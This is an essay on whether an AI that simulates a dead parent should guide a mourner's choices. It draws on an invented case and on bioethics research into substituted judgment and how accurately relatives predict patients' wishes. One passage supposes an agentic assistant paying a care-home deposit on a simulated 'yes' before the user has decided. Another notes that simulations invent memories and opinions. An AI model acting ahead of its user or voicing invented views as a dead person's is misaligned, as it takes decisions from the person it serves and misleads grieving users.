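# Should an AI decide for someone by simulating a dead loved one?

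## What people ask, and how it differs from deciding for a patient

After a death, people often wonder what the dead person would have wanted them to do, and some now ask an AI. The AI answers with a simulation, which is an imitation or prediction of what a particular person would say or choose. A chatbot that talks as or about a particular dead person is called a griefbot (or a deadbot or generative ghost). Researchers have written about griefbots mostly in connection with comfort and remembrance. Asking for help with a decision raises a further problem, because someone may act on the reply.

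When illness leaves a patient unable to choose a treatment, doctors ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades and found that relatives often guess wrong. Only some of that research applies to what an AI can do for a mourner.

In an invented case, a woman named Ruth has died, leaving several years of text messages and a few letters but no instructions about her remains. Her daughter Maya asks an AI where to scatter Ruth's ashes, whether Maya's widowed father should move to a care home, and whether to take a job abroad.

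### How the question reaches an AI

Maya doesn't need a special product. She can describe her mother, Ruth, to a general chatbot in a few sentences and ask what Ruth would have thought of the job. The reply will probably talk about Ruth in the third person. Or she can tell the same chatbot to play Ruth and ask, "Mum, should I go?" For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Twenty had used a general chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT.

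*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a dedicated service, Project December, which lets customers upload material from a dead loved one and then chat with the result. Another service, HereAfter, has an app that interviews people while they are alive. Relatives later talk to a chatbot that can play back their recordings and show their photographs. This difference matters for a question like the one about the ashes, because an interviewer could have asked Ruth, while a bot that Maya builds afterwards has only what Ruth left behind.

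Morris and Brubaker reserve the term "generative ghost" for systems more ambitious than most griefbots. A generative ghost produces new content in character, and it may also be an agent that can carry out complex tasks with little oversight. An agent can quickly act on an answer. If Maya's assistant can send email and make payments, a simulated "yes" from Ruth could lead it to pay a deposit at a care home before Maya has asked herself whether her mother would really have agreed.

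### How a language model produces the answer

Nearly all current versions use a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the reply is complete.

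Nobody consults Ruth in this procedure. If the reply resembles her more than it resembles mothers in general, that has to come from the record, meaning everything the AI has about her, both her own words and what others report.

The simplest way to supply a record is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. Maya writes that Ruth was a retired nurse, funny and cautious, who hated fuss. The software puts this description before the question, with an instruction to answer as Ruth, and the model continues in a way that fits. A record like this need not include anything the dead person wrote. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, gave GPT-4 little more than a mourner's description of the person, and one participant still addressed the result as "Grandpa" and asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?"

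With retrieval, the software stores Ruth's letters and messages, searches them for passages relevant to the question, and copies the best matches into the prompt. Fredbot, a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from his dead father's papers, replies only with exact quotes, according to Morris and Brubaker. Most language models instead compose something new from the passages, which requires interpreting them. Suppose Ruth once texted, after visiting a friend, that she would go mad in a care home. A search would find the message, but the message wouldn't show whether Ruth meant the remark to apply to her husband, and the model may write as though she did.

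Developers can also fine-tune the model on the person's texts, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match that person's way of writing. The engineer Eugenia Kuyda used an early form of this when she trained a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman, who had died in an accident. Some bioethicists have proposed something similar for patients. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes the personalised predictor (P4), which could use a language model adapted to one patient's writings and earlier statements to predict that patient's treatment choices.

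Fine-tuning on someone's messages is likely to capture how they wrote before it captures their judgment. Almost every text Ruth sent shows her spelling, her jokes or her way of signing off, but there may be none that gives her opinion about a daughter moving to another continent. The model will produce an opinion anyway, in the same convincing voice, because it generates a plausible continuation whether or not her messages cover the question. One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed an old photograph to her simulated grandmother and received a detailed reply about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had invented it. An invented opinion would be even harder to catch, because there may be no event to check it against.

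### Consulting the dead before AI

People sought guidance from the dead long before they had chatbots. Morris and Brubaker describe how Spiritualist mediums in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to reach the dead by telegraph and wireless radio, and they note that communicating with dead ancestors is an ordinary custom for many people in East Asia. It is not rare in the United States either. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 125 Final Topline* (2023), a survey of 5,079 adults, 28% said that in the past year they had told dead family members about events in their lives. Only 15% said that a dead relative had communicated with them, whereas a chatbot answers every time.

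Psychologists call the lasting inner relationship with someone who has died a continuing bond. *Still With Me?* (Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues, 2022) recounts that researchers in the twentieth century tended to think these bonds got in the way of healthy grieving, and only later came to see them as possibly helpful. Dennis Klass, one of the originators of the newer model, reached it through fieldwork with a self-help group of bereaved parents. According to a published conversation between Steffen and Klass, conventional theories did not fit what he saw, so he turned to Japanese ancestor rituals to understand what the parents were doing.

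In an early study, *Grief and the Role of the Inner Representation of the Deceased*, Marwit and Klass (1995) asked 71 adults to describe a significant death and identified four roles that the dead played in the survivors' lives: role model, situation-specific guidance, values clarification and remembrance formation. Maya's question about the job looks like a request for situation-specific guidance, though asking herself what Ruth had taught her about work and family would be closer to values clarification. People who had been close to the dead person, or who had lost them suddenly, were more likely to give them such a role. Marwit and Klass also expected a link with how far people had resolved their grief, but found none. The sample was small, but the result does not support the idea that only people stuck in mourning consult the dead.

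Later researchers included the habit in their questionnaires. In one version of the Continuing Bonds Scale, mourners rate how true it is that they imagine the loved one's viewpoint when making decisions and use it as a guide. Grief counselling sites recommend the practice. What's Your Grief's *16 Tips for Continuing Bonds with People We've Lost* includes imagining the advice the person would have given on a tough decision. Some mourners experience the guidance as coming from outside themselves. Respondents in *Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences* felt that the dead had instructed them in managing their affairs.

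It is unclear whether any of this helps mourners. Field, Gal-Oz and Bonanno (2003), in *Continuing bonds and adjustment at 5 years*, found that among 39 bereaved spouses, those with stronger bonds had more grief symptoms over the five years after the death. Hopf and colleagues surveyed 364 mourners in Germany and separated "externalised" bonds, such as mistaking a stranger's voice for the dead person's, from "internalised" ones, such as treating the dead person as a role model. In theory, internalised bonds are the healthy kind. Among the women, about 90% of the sample, both kinds correlated almost equally with symptoms of complicated grief (0.32 for internalised bonds and 0.35 for externalised). Neither study can show causation, since intense grief may itself strengthen the bond. Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of continuing bonds following bereavement*, note that earlier studies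 could not confirm whether keeping a bond helps more than letting it go.

These studies measured grief, not decisions, so they don't show whether people choose better or worse when they consult the dead. They also apply only partly to AI. When Maya imagines her mother's advice, she draws on her own memories and knows she is imagining it. Because a chatbot's reply comes from outside her own mind and may contain things she would never have thought of, she could easily mistake it for new information about what Ruth believed.

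There seems to be no published count of how often griefbot users want advice. Li and Lan asked their interviewees which topics they usually discussed but give no tally. They suggest that people who simulate a parent may want guidance while people who simulate a partner may want intimacy, but their data could not separate the two. The grandson in the study by Manning and colleagues is evidence that requests for advice occur, but not that they are common.

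### Deciding for a patient and deciding for oneself

In medicine, a surrogate is someone, often the next of kin, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot. Some patients have left an advance directive, a document written while they could still decide. It states which treatments they would accept or refuse, or names the person who should choose for them. Often there is no directive, or it does not cover the situation.

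In many countries the surrogate must then use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, if able. Wilkinson and colleagues divide this idea into two parts. The first is a question of fact, or at least of prediction: what would this patient choose now if they had the capacity? The second is the moral claim that this choice is the right one. The surrogate may not decide by personal preference, or even by a sincere view of what would be best for the patient. Under the main alternative, the best-interests standard, the surrogate does decide by what would be best for the patient. This is the usual rule for young children, who have never been able to make such decisions and so have left no choices to reconstruct.

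A surrogate decides for a patient who cannot decide, whereas Maya can decide for herself and is consulting someone who no longer can. The prediction may be of the same sort in both cases, but the moral claim that goes with it in medicine does not automatically apply to Maya. Wilkinson and colleagues ground substituted judgment in respect for the patient as someone who used to run their own life. Ruth ran her own life, but she did not run Maya's. Respect for autonomy is why a surrogate should follow the patient, and it is also why everyone else should leave a capable adult's choices to her.

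A wrong guess also harms different people. If a surrogate is wrong, the patient undergoes a treatment they would have refused, or goes without one they wanted. If a simulation of Ruth is wrong about the job, Maya is the one who moves abroad or stays home and regrets it. A surrogate also usually has to answer, because the doctors have to do something, while Maya can decide about the job without knowing what her mother would have said.

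How far the reversal goes depends on which question Maya is asking. When she asks about Ruth's ashes, her position is close to a surrogate's, because the matter is Ruth's own, Ruth cannot speak, and somebody has to act. A note from Ruth naming a particular beach would serve much the same purpose as an advance directive.

The care home question concerns a third person, Maya's father. If he can still decide, the decision is his. If he cannot, someone must decide for him, based on what he would have chosen (substituted judgment) or what would be good for him (the best-interests standard). Neither standard is about what his wife Ruth would have chosen for him. Her view could still be useful as evidence of his wishes, because she lived with him and may have known better than Maya how he felt about leaving the house. But if a simulated Ruth replies "keep your father at home," it is unclear whether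 that reflects his wishes or hers.

The decision about the job abroad concerns Maya's own life, and there is no patient to decide for. She wants the simulation to give her a parent's advice, which she was free to ignore while Ruth was alive.

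## What the question means, and how much the answer should count

When Maya asks "What would Mum want me to do?", she could mean at least four things. The right reply may depend on which one she means, but a chatbot can reply without finding out.

### Four readings of the question

Maya may be asking about a wish that Ruth actually expressed, perhaps in a letter saying she wanted her ashes scattered on a certain beach. This is a question about the past, and Maya can settle it by finding the letter.

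Maya may be asking what Ruth would choose in her place. Somebody then has to decide which of Ruth's traits and circumstances to keep, because Ruth with her own caution and nursing career might choose differently than she would with Maya's ambitions and savings.

She may want the advice Ruth would give. People often advise others to do what they would never do themselves, especially when they think the other person is braver or has fewer ties.

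Or she may be asking what Ruth would hope for, or what Ruth could accept. These can differ, because a mother can hope for one outcome and still be content with several.

Even in medicine, what a person would choose can differ from what she would want someone else to do. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, describe a patient who would have her ventilator switched off if she could decide. She might prefer that a relative keep it running if giving the order to switch it off would leave the relative with terrible guilt.

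The job abroad shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose Ruth turned down a hospital post in Canada at thirty and told a friend years later that she wished she had gone. In her last months she often said how glad she was that Maya lived twenty minutes away. She never mentioned a job like this one, so she left no expressed wish about it. Her choice at thirty suggests that she would stay if she were in Maya's place, but her regret suggests that she would advise Maya to leave. She would probably hope to have her daughter nearby, and she could probably accept either choice. A chatbot that replies "Your mum would want you to go" gives only one of these answers, and Maya may not notice that there were others.

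The answer also depends on whether the AI simulates Ruth as she was when she died or as she might be now. Suppose she died three years ago, and since then Maya's father has had two falls and Maya has separated from her partner. Ruth knew none of this when she died. She might think differently if she were told the news today, and if she had lived through those years, she might have changed in ways that the news alone would not explain. In discussing predictions of patients' choices, Wilkinson and colleagues report the related worry that people often cannot foresee what they will want until they are in the situation, because preferences develop in response to events. The record of Ruth's life ends at her death, so the AI has to make up more to simulate a more up-to-date version of her.

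Maya should normally follow the views Ruth held in life when deciding about the ashes, because Ruth was settling her own affairs. A simulation of her mother that lacks information about the falls would be of little use to Maya in deciding about the job.

### Is there a fact about what Ruth would have decided?

Even if Maya settles on one reading and asks what Ruth would choose in her place, there may be no single answer. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) raised this problem in *What the patient would have decided*, where they called substituted judgment in medicine "indeterminate in content". The usual wording asks what the patient would decide if she were competent, meaning able to understand the choice and make it. But it doesn't specify how competent to imagine her, or which beliefs, mood and circumstances to imagine her having.

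*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) says a surrogate could imagine the patient when she was last able to decide, when her mind was at its best, behaving as she typically did, or in better conditions for thinking than she ever had. These can produce different decisions. Ruth at forty-five might have helped Maya leave, but on a bad night in her last winter she might have begged her to stay.

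So far the objection shows only that the question is incomplete, but someone could also argue that even a complete question may have no answer. If nobody tossed a coin, there is arguably no fact about which side it would have shown. If Ruth was truly torn, her decision might have depended on something as small as who telephoned that morning. In that case she could have gone either way, and there is nothing more to know. More letters would not settle the question, and an AI would need some way to report this without picking a side.

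Asking what someone would choose also raises a logical puzzle. If a stroke patient were competent, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke and would have no reason to take medicine for one, but that is obviously no argument for withholding the medicine. Similarly, if Ruth were alive, Maya's father would not be a widower, and perhaps nobody would be discussing a care home. Broström thinks a few clarifications can dispose of this objection. Maya should imagine Ruth looking at the present situation as it is.

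Philosophers have tried to state the repair more exactly using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Johansson and Broström accept that this may avoid the puzzle, but argue that the repairs so far show too little understanding of the moral reasons for substituted judgment. Those reasons matter because nobody can say which situation to imagine without knowing why the imagined decision should count.

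One reply to the objection is to specify the conditions under which the imagined person would choose. Broström argues for favourable conditions, in which the patient knows the facts, has thought the matter through and isn't unduly swayed by other people. Andersson and Johansson, in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, imagine a patient who is fully aware of what it would be like to live with each outcome. This suits Maya, who doesn't want advice from a mother who is misinformed or angry. But every improvement makes the imagined Ruth less like the woman who wrote the messages. A perfectly informed Ruth with no fear of flying might be wiser, but Maya might not recognise her.

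Phillips and Wendler give the imagined choice much less weight. On their "endorsed life" approach, a surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, including the influence she wanted to have on others. Guessing what she would choose is only a rule of thumb for finding that option. If she always misjudged probabilities, the surrogate has no reason to repeat her mistake. If she would have refused intravenous antibiotics because she avoided needles, the surrogate should ask why she avoided them, since a fear she wished she didn't have would be a poor reason to let an infection spread.

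This is an improvement, because Ruth did hold certain values, whereas she never made a decision about this job. The approach won't always yield one answer. Ruth may have valued both independence and having her family around her, and nothing she did may show which she would have put first. Her values can show Maya what her mother would have cared about in the decision, but the approach concerns choices about the patient's own life, and this choice is about Maya's.

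Broström also suggests that a surrogate may not need a detailed specification. In work with Johansson, he proposes that the point of substituted judgment is the attitude behind it. A surrogate who tries to decide as the patient would takes the patient's perspective seriously, and someone close to the patient may find it almost impossible to do otherwise. If she tries sincerely but gets it wrong, the mistake alone does no moral harm. Broström finds this more convincing for permanently unconscious patients than for those who will recover, and the dead are closer to the permanently unconscious.

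If he is right, Maya does something worthwhile when she tries to see the job through her mother's eyes, even if there is no fact for her to discover. But the value then lies in her effort, and she doesn't make that effort if a chatbot produces an answer for her.

### The argument for letting the simulation decide

Someone who obeys a griefbot because "it's what she would have wanted" is relying on an argument with three premises:

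1. Maya can learn from the simulation what Ruth would want.
2. What Ruth would want has authority over Maya's choice.
3. An AI may speak for Ruth, so that its answer counts as hers.

If all of these are true, Maya should follow the simulation's answer. The claim about knowledge is doubtful, since even close relatives often guess wrong. But even if the simulation never makes a mistake, the argument fails unless Ruth's wish has authority and an AI is permitted to deliver it.

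### Does Ruth's wish have authority?

The obvious source of authority is respect for Ruth's autonomy, as in medicine. The history of substituted judgment suggests how far that authority extends. According to Phillips and Wendler, English courts introduced it in the early nineteenth century, in cases about people who could no longer manage their own property. Until then, judges could spend a person's money only for that person's benefit, even when the person would clearly have wanted to help relatives in need. Substituted judgment let judges take that wish into account. American courts extended the idea to medical treatment in the 1970s. In both settings the imagined wish governs the person's own money or body, but Maya's career never belonged to Ruth.

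Broström doubts that autonomy supports even the medical version. He and Johansson examined the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices. Choosing develops people's abilities and feels good, people tend to know their own interests best, and there may be value in choosing freely and in taking responsibility for the result. They argue that none of these reasons clearly applies to a choice that nobody made. An imagined Ruth doesn't develop any abilities or take responsibility for anything. Broström admits that someone could find a reason that does apply, so he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

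Perhaps the dead have interests that the living can damage, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought. He held that an interest is fulfilled when what a person wanted comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. In his view, a man is harmed when people in a distant town believe a vicious lie about him, even if he never hears of it, and Feinberg saw no reason why the man's death should change that.

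Ernest Partridge objected that an interest needs somebody to have it. *The interests of the dead* quotes his summary of the absurdity: "We owe X to P, and there is no P". George Pitcher avoided this problem by counting the living person, before death, as the victim. On his account, if Maya ignores the letter about the beach, she harms the woman who wrote it. Critics answer that nothing Maya does now can change a life that is over. Partridge still thought it wrong to break a promise to the dead or set aside a will, because the living make plans for after their deaths and need to trust others to honour them.

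Andersson and Johansson discuss a similar idea from Ronald Dworkin, who separated experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well as a whole. He compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work. Andersson and Johansson find it puzzling that an unconscious patient could have critical interests merely because she used to have them. It is no less puzzling how someone who has died could have them.

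Maya can decide about the job without resolving this dispute, because even if Feinberg was right, having an interest in a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it. While Ruth was alive, she had an obvious interest in whether her daughter lived nearby, and Maya would have been unkind to ignore it. But Ruth had no right to decide then, and it would be strange if her death had given her one.

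A promise would be different. If Maya had promised her mother not to move abroad while her father was alive, she would have a reason to stay. But that reason would come from something Maya did, and she would not need a simulation to know about it.

### Taking guidance and handing over the choice

A better case for listening to a simulated Ruth starts from Maya's autonomy. Competent adults let other people guide them all the time. They consult their parents, follow a religious teacher or keep up a family tradition they could have dropped. If Maya believes a daughter should give great weight to her mother's judgment, telling her to think more like an individualist doesn't respect her autonomy. Ruth's wish then counts because Maya wants it to, which requires no theory about the interests of the dead.

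This argument allows Maya to take guidance, but she can do that without handing over the choice. If the simulation says that Maya was miserable in the heat in Spain and that her father will have nobody to ring at night, she can check both points against what she knows. Whether they are good reasons doesn't depend on who or what produced them. If she hands over the choice, she commits to the answer before hearing it, and the reasons no longer matter. A practical test is whether she could disagree with the reply and do the opposite without feeling that she had disobeyed her mother.

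Deferring to a living mother is also safer than deferring to a simulated one. Ruth could have asked about the salary, noticed that Maya sounded flat whenever she talked about staying, changed her mind over a week or refused to decide. If the decision had turned out badly, Ruth would have shared the blame. A language model can imitate these responses, but nobody is answerable for what it generates. And if Maya wrote the description of Ruth given to the model, she may be deferring to her own opinions.

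Maya may still hand over some choices. An adult is free to choose between two jobs by tossing a coin, but people who do that know they are leaving the choice to chance. Maya's consent to let the chatbot decide is worth much less if she mistakenly believes that her mother is deciding. The decision also remains hers, and she can take it back at any point before she acts. She loses that chance if an AI agent emails her acceptance to the employer.

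Wilkinson and colleagues describe a proposed tool, the "digital life model", that comes closer to what Maya needs. It would simulate a competent adult's own outlook in different possible futures, to help them reflect on how they might later judge a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues think even imperfect predictions could be valuable, as long as people put them in context and don't treat them as authoritative. Maya's future self will have to live with the job, so she has a stronger claim on the decision than Ruth does. If a prediction about that future self should only be advisory, a prediction about Ruth should be too.

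### Can an AI speak for Ruth?

Even for a decision that was Ruth's to make, such as where her ashes should go, an AI's prediction would count for less than her own word. Funer and Hempeler (2026) give two reasons for this in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They write about patients, but their reasoning also applies here.

One reason is that a statement a patient has thought about and written down is direct evidence of her preference, while a prediction is inferred from other data. The other reason would hold even if the prediction were perfect. Funer and Hempeler take it from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a patient who writes an advance directive is making a choice, as well as giving evidence of what she would choose. A wedding vow works in much the same way, because correctly predicting that a bride will say "I do" does not make her married. A perfect simulation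 of Ruth could show Maya which instructions her mother would have given, but Ruth still would not have made that choice herself.

Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's expressed wishes above presumed ones, and presumed wishes above the best-interests standard. They place AI predictions among the presumed wishes, as a possible help when the patient left no instructions. They also report objections to using predictions even then. Some bioethicists hold that a surrogate should decide for reasons the patient would have endorsed, so choosing the right treatment isn't enough. Others point out that patients may care how their preferences are worked out. Ruth, for example, might have been happy to let Maya guess her wishes but appalled to have software infer them from her text messages.

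### How strictly people want their own wishes followed

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, ask whether it matters more what is decided or who decides. Researchers have asked patients similar questions, and many patients care a good deal about who decides.

Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 dialysis patients and asked whether they would want dialysis continued if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would allow no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

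Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analysed existing data on inpatients at five American teaching hospitals. Among 513 older patients, 363 (70.8%) wanted their family and doctor to decide about resuscitation if they could no longer decide themselves, and the rest wanted their own stated preference followed. Among 646 seriously ill patients, 504 (78.0%) wanted their family and doctor to decide. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, report almost the same share among seriously ill patients in pain (277 of 362, or 77%), but their data came from the same research programme and may include some of the same people.

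These results probably differ from Sehgal's partly because the questions were different. Puchalski and colleagues compared only two options, so a patient who wanted to allow a little leeway couldn't say so. Patients could also give these answers and still care about their own preferences. In other research, most patients preferred the method that predicted their wishes more accurately over one that spared their families stress. And the patients who gave up control gave it to their relatives and doctors, who would know the facts when the decision was made, but the study didn't ask them about software.

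The findings still weaken the argument for obeying a simulation. Many patients would let their family overrule their stated wishes about resuscitation. Ruth may have felt the same about her ashes. If so, Maya could follow a simulation that correctly predicted which beach her mother preferred and still go against her mother's wish that the family choose.

Some doctors and bioethicists argue that substituted judgment has no sound moral basis. They cite findings like these, along with evidence that surrogates are bad at guessing what patients want and that patients' preferences change. They suggest replacing substituted judgment with a best-interests standard based on community norms, or with an approach that works from the story of the patient's life and puts dignity and individuality ahead of autonomy.

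*Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014) argues that three such empirical objections give no reason to abandon the standard. That seems right as far as it goes, since a standard can be correct even if people often fail to meet it. The leeway studies even fit the standard, because a surrogate who uses her own judgment when the patient wanted her to is doing what the patient would have wanted. But the dispute is not over. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* reports that several commentators shared Daniel Brudney's doubts about the moral value of substituted judgment and were still reluctant to abandon it.

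### The ashes, the care home and the job

Ruth's wish counts most in deciding what happens to her ashes. A letter naming a beach should normally settle the matter, and Feinberg and Partridge could agree on this for different reasons. If the council has since closed the beach, Maya can ask what her mother liked about it and look for another place that has it. Without a letter, a simulated preference is weak evidence. It could reasonably break a tie, but it shouldn't overrule Maya's father, who may want somewhere he can still reach with a walking stick.

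Ruth's wish counts for much less in the decision about the care home, because her views there matter mainly as evidence of what her husband wants. A promise could complicate this. Suppose Maya promised Ruth that she would never put her father in a home. Maya would then have a real reason to look for alternatives, but the promise can't cancel her father's claim to safe care, or his right to move if he wants to. Ruth can no longer release Maya from the promise, and a chatbot can't do it for her by writing "I let you off, love." But good evidence that Ruth would have released Maya if she had known about the falls could still rightly ease Maya's conscience.

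In deciding about the job, Ruth's wish counts only as much as Maya chooses, and it matters a great deal which question Maya is asking. What Ruth would have done in her place is mostly information about Ruth, while Ruth's advice is useful for the reasons she would give. But Maya may already know that she wants to go, and may really be asking whether her mother would have minded. The record may help most with that question, because Ruth spent twenty years getting used to her daughter's decisions and probably left plenty of evidence of how she took them.

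## How accurately relatives predict a loved one's choice

Maya may feel that she can answer for her mother without a chatbot, because she knew Ruth all her life. Patients' relatives often feel the same way, and medical researchers have tested whether they are right. The results show roughly how accurately close relatives predict a patient's choice, and an AI would have to be more accurate than that.

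### How researchers test relatives

The standard experiment pairs a patient who can still make decisions with the person who would act as their surrogate, usually a spouse or a grown child. The patient reads a description of a hypothetical illness and says whether they would accept a particular treatment. The relative separately reads the same description and predicts the patient's answer. Researchers repeat this with other illnesses and treatments, then count how often the two answers match.

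In one scenario quoted by Shalowitz and colleagues, the patient imagines that a major stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. After a few months, her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her relative has to guess her answer.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined the results of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Together, the studies presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. Overall, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

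Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than relatives.

More recent reviews have found similar results. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, examined 25 studies and found general agreement that surrogates predict poorly, but warned that the quality of the methods varied and that the findings might not apply widely. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, looked at predictions for people who had dementia or were imagining having it. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. That is hardly an improvement on 68%, especially since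 the median gives larger studies no extra weight.

Some individual studies report much better results. In one, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but that group had only eight pairs, and there were only three kinds of care to choose from. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) has a more impressive result. It reports that husbands and wives were wrong only 13% of the time about a scenario with cognitive impairment and 26% of the time about one with physical pain. Clayton and colleagues list this as 87% and 74% accuracy among 2,750 couples. They also list an earlier analysis of the same number of couples, in which spouses were wrong in 12–22% of cases and unsure in another 11–16%. A low error rate can therefore overstate accuracy if some people answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

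All these figures come from experiments about hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives are less accurate in real cases, because they have to absorb medical facts in a hospital while frightened and grieving. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that scoring accuracy distracts researchers from how surrogates really decide.

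### Why 68% needs a baseline

Relatives' accuracy of 68% is better than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options, but it can be worse than always guessing the most common choice. If 70% of patients choose the same option, someone who always guesses that option will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients.

Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of the American public to write a simple rule for predicting patients' choices. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. They tested the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that had enough data. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Both figures are well above the relatives' 68% across all scenarios, probably because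 the scenarios with enough data were easier than the rest.

Although relatives had known the patient for years, on average they predicted the patient's choice no more accurately than the rule, which took no account of who the patient was.

In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (2000), Smucker, Houts and colleagues compared surrogates chosen by 401 outpatients aged 65 or over with a model that predicted the most common choice. Across four treatments in nine illnesses, the surrogates were no more accurate than the model. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (2002), Houts, Smucker and colleagues asked older outpatients the same questions three times over two years. This time the model was more accurate than the surrogates, but it needed updating because the most common choice on several questions had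 changed, always towards refusing treatment.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss survey, asked 667 people aged 50 or over about their own wishes and their partner's. 94.6% wanted to forgo life-prolonging measures if an accident or illness left them incapacitated and doctors thought recovery unlikely. A baseline of always guessing "forgo" would therefore have been right about 95% of the time. No more than 81% of respondents correctly identified their partner's answer on any question, though on the treatment questions they could also choose "don't know", which lowered their scores.

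### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. In the following invented example, 100 patients accept or refuse a treatment and their relatives predict those choices.

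| | Relative predicts "accept" | Relative predicts "refuse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient accepts | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Patient refuses | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The relatives are right about 54 + 14 = 68 patients. If they assigned their 70 predictions of "accept" and 30 of "refuse" to patients at random, both answers would be "accept" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "refuse" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" on a common scale, which *The congruence between the preferred and actual places of death* uses for a study of cancer patients.

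Predicting "accept" for everybody would be right for 70 patients, two more than the relatives get right. But those predictions have a kappa of 0 because they don't distinguish one patient from another. They miss all 30 people who refuse, while the relatives identify 14 of them. If Maya wants to know whether her mother was unusual, a method that gives everyone the same answer can't help her.

In the example, the relatives do better than a coin toss and random matching, and worse only than someone who always guesses the most common choice. The comparisons by Shalowitz, Smucker and their colleagues support that limited criticism of relatives, but they don't show that relatives know nothing about the patient. People sometimes sum up this research by saying that relatives do no better than chance, which is too harsh.

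Still, relatives can know very little about what a patient would choose. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler, Meier and colleagues asked chronically ill older patients whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia, then asked family members and doctors to predict the answers. Agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, never rose above 0.3. Most patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so a high percentage was easy to reach. Yet 87% of patients thought their family would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctor would. Only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with the family member, and 7% with the doctor.

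### Why relatives get it wrong

Relatives often assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves, which psychologists call projection. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* found projection in both husbands and wives, whether or not the couple had talked about treatment.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, looked for the same habit in 153 British adults with partners. They described a burdensome treatment, lowered its chance of success in steps from 90% to 10%, and noted where each participant switched from accepting to refusing it. Participants chose for themselves, chose on their partner's behalf, and predicted what their partner would choose. On average, the switching point participants chose for themselves and the one they predicted for their partner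 differed by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Projecting one's own views onto a partner can be reasonable, since partners may have similar views and someone with no better evidence may do well to start from their own. But projection fails when the two people differ, and the relative may not be able to tell from their own thoughts that they do. Batteux and colleagues did not ask the partners, so they couldn't tell how often the predictions were right.

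The study also found that people don't always follow their own predictions. Participants would accept treatment for their partner at a chance of success about 5 percentage points lower than they thought the partner would require. Batteux and colleagues explain that a surrogate may be thinking about what the patient would do, what the patient should do, what the surrogate would do in the patient's place, or simply what the surrogate wants. Maya could easily shift between these when considering a care home for her father. Relatives predict better when researchers specifically tell them to use substituted judgment, according to *Family decision making at end of life* (2005), a review of 51 studies.

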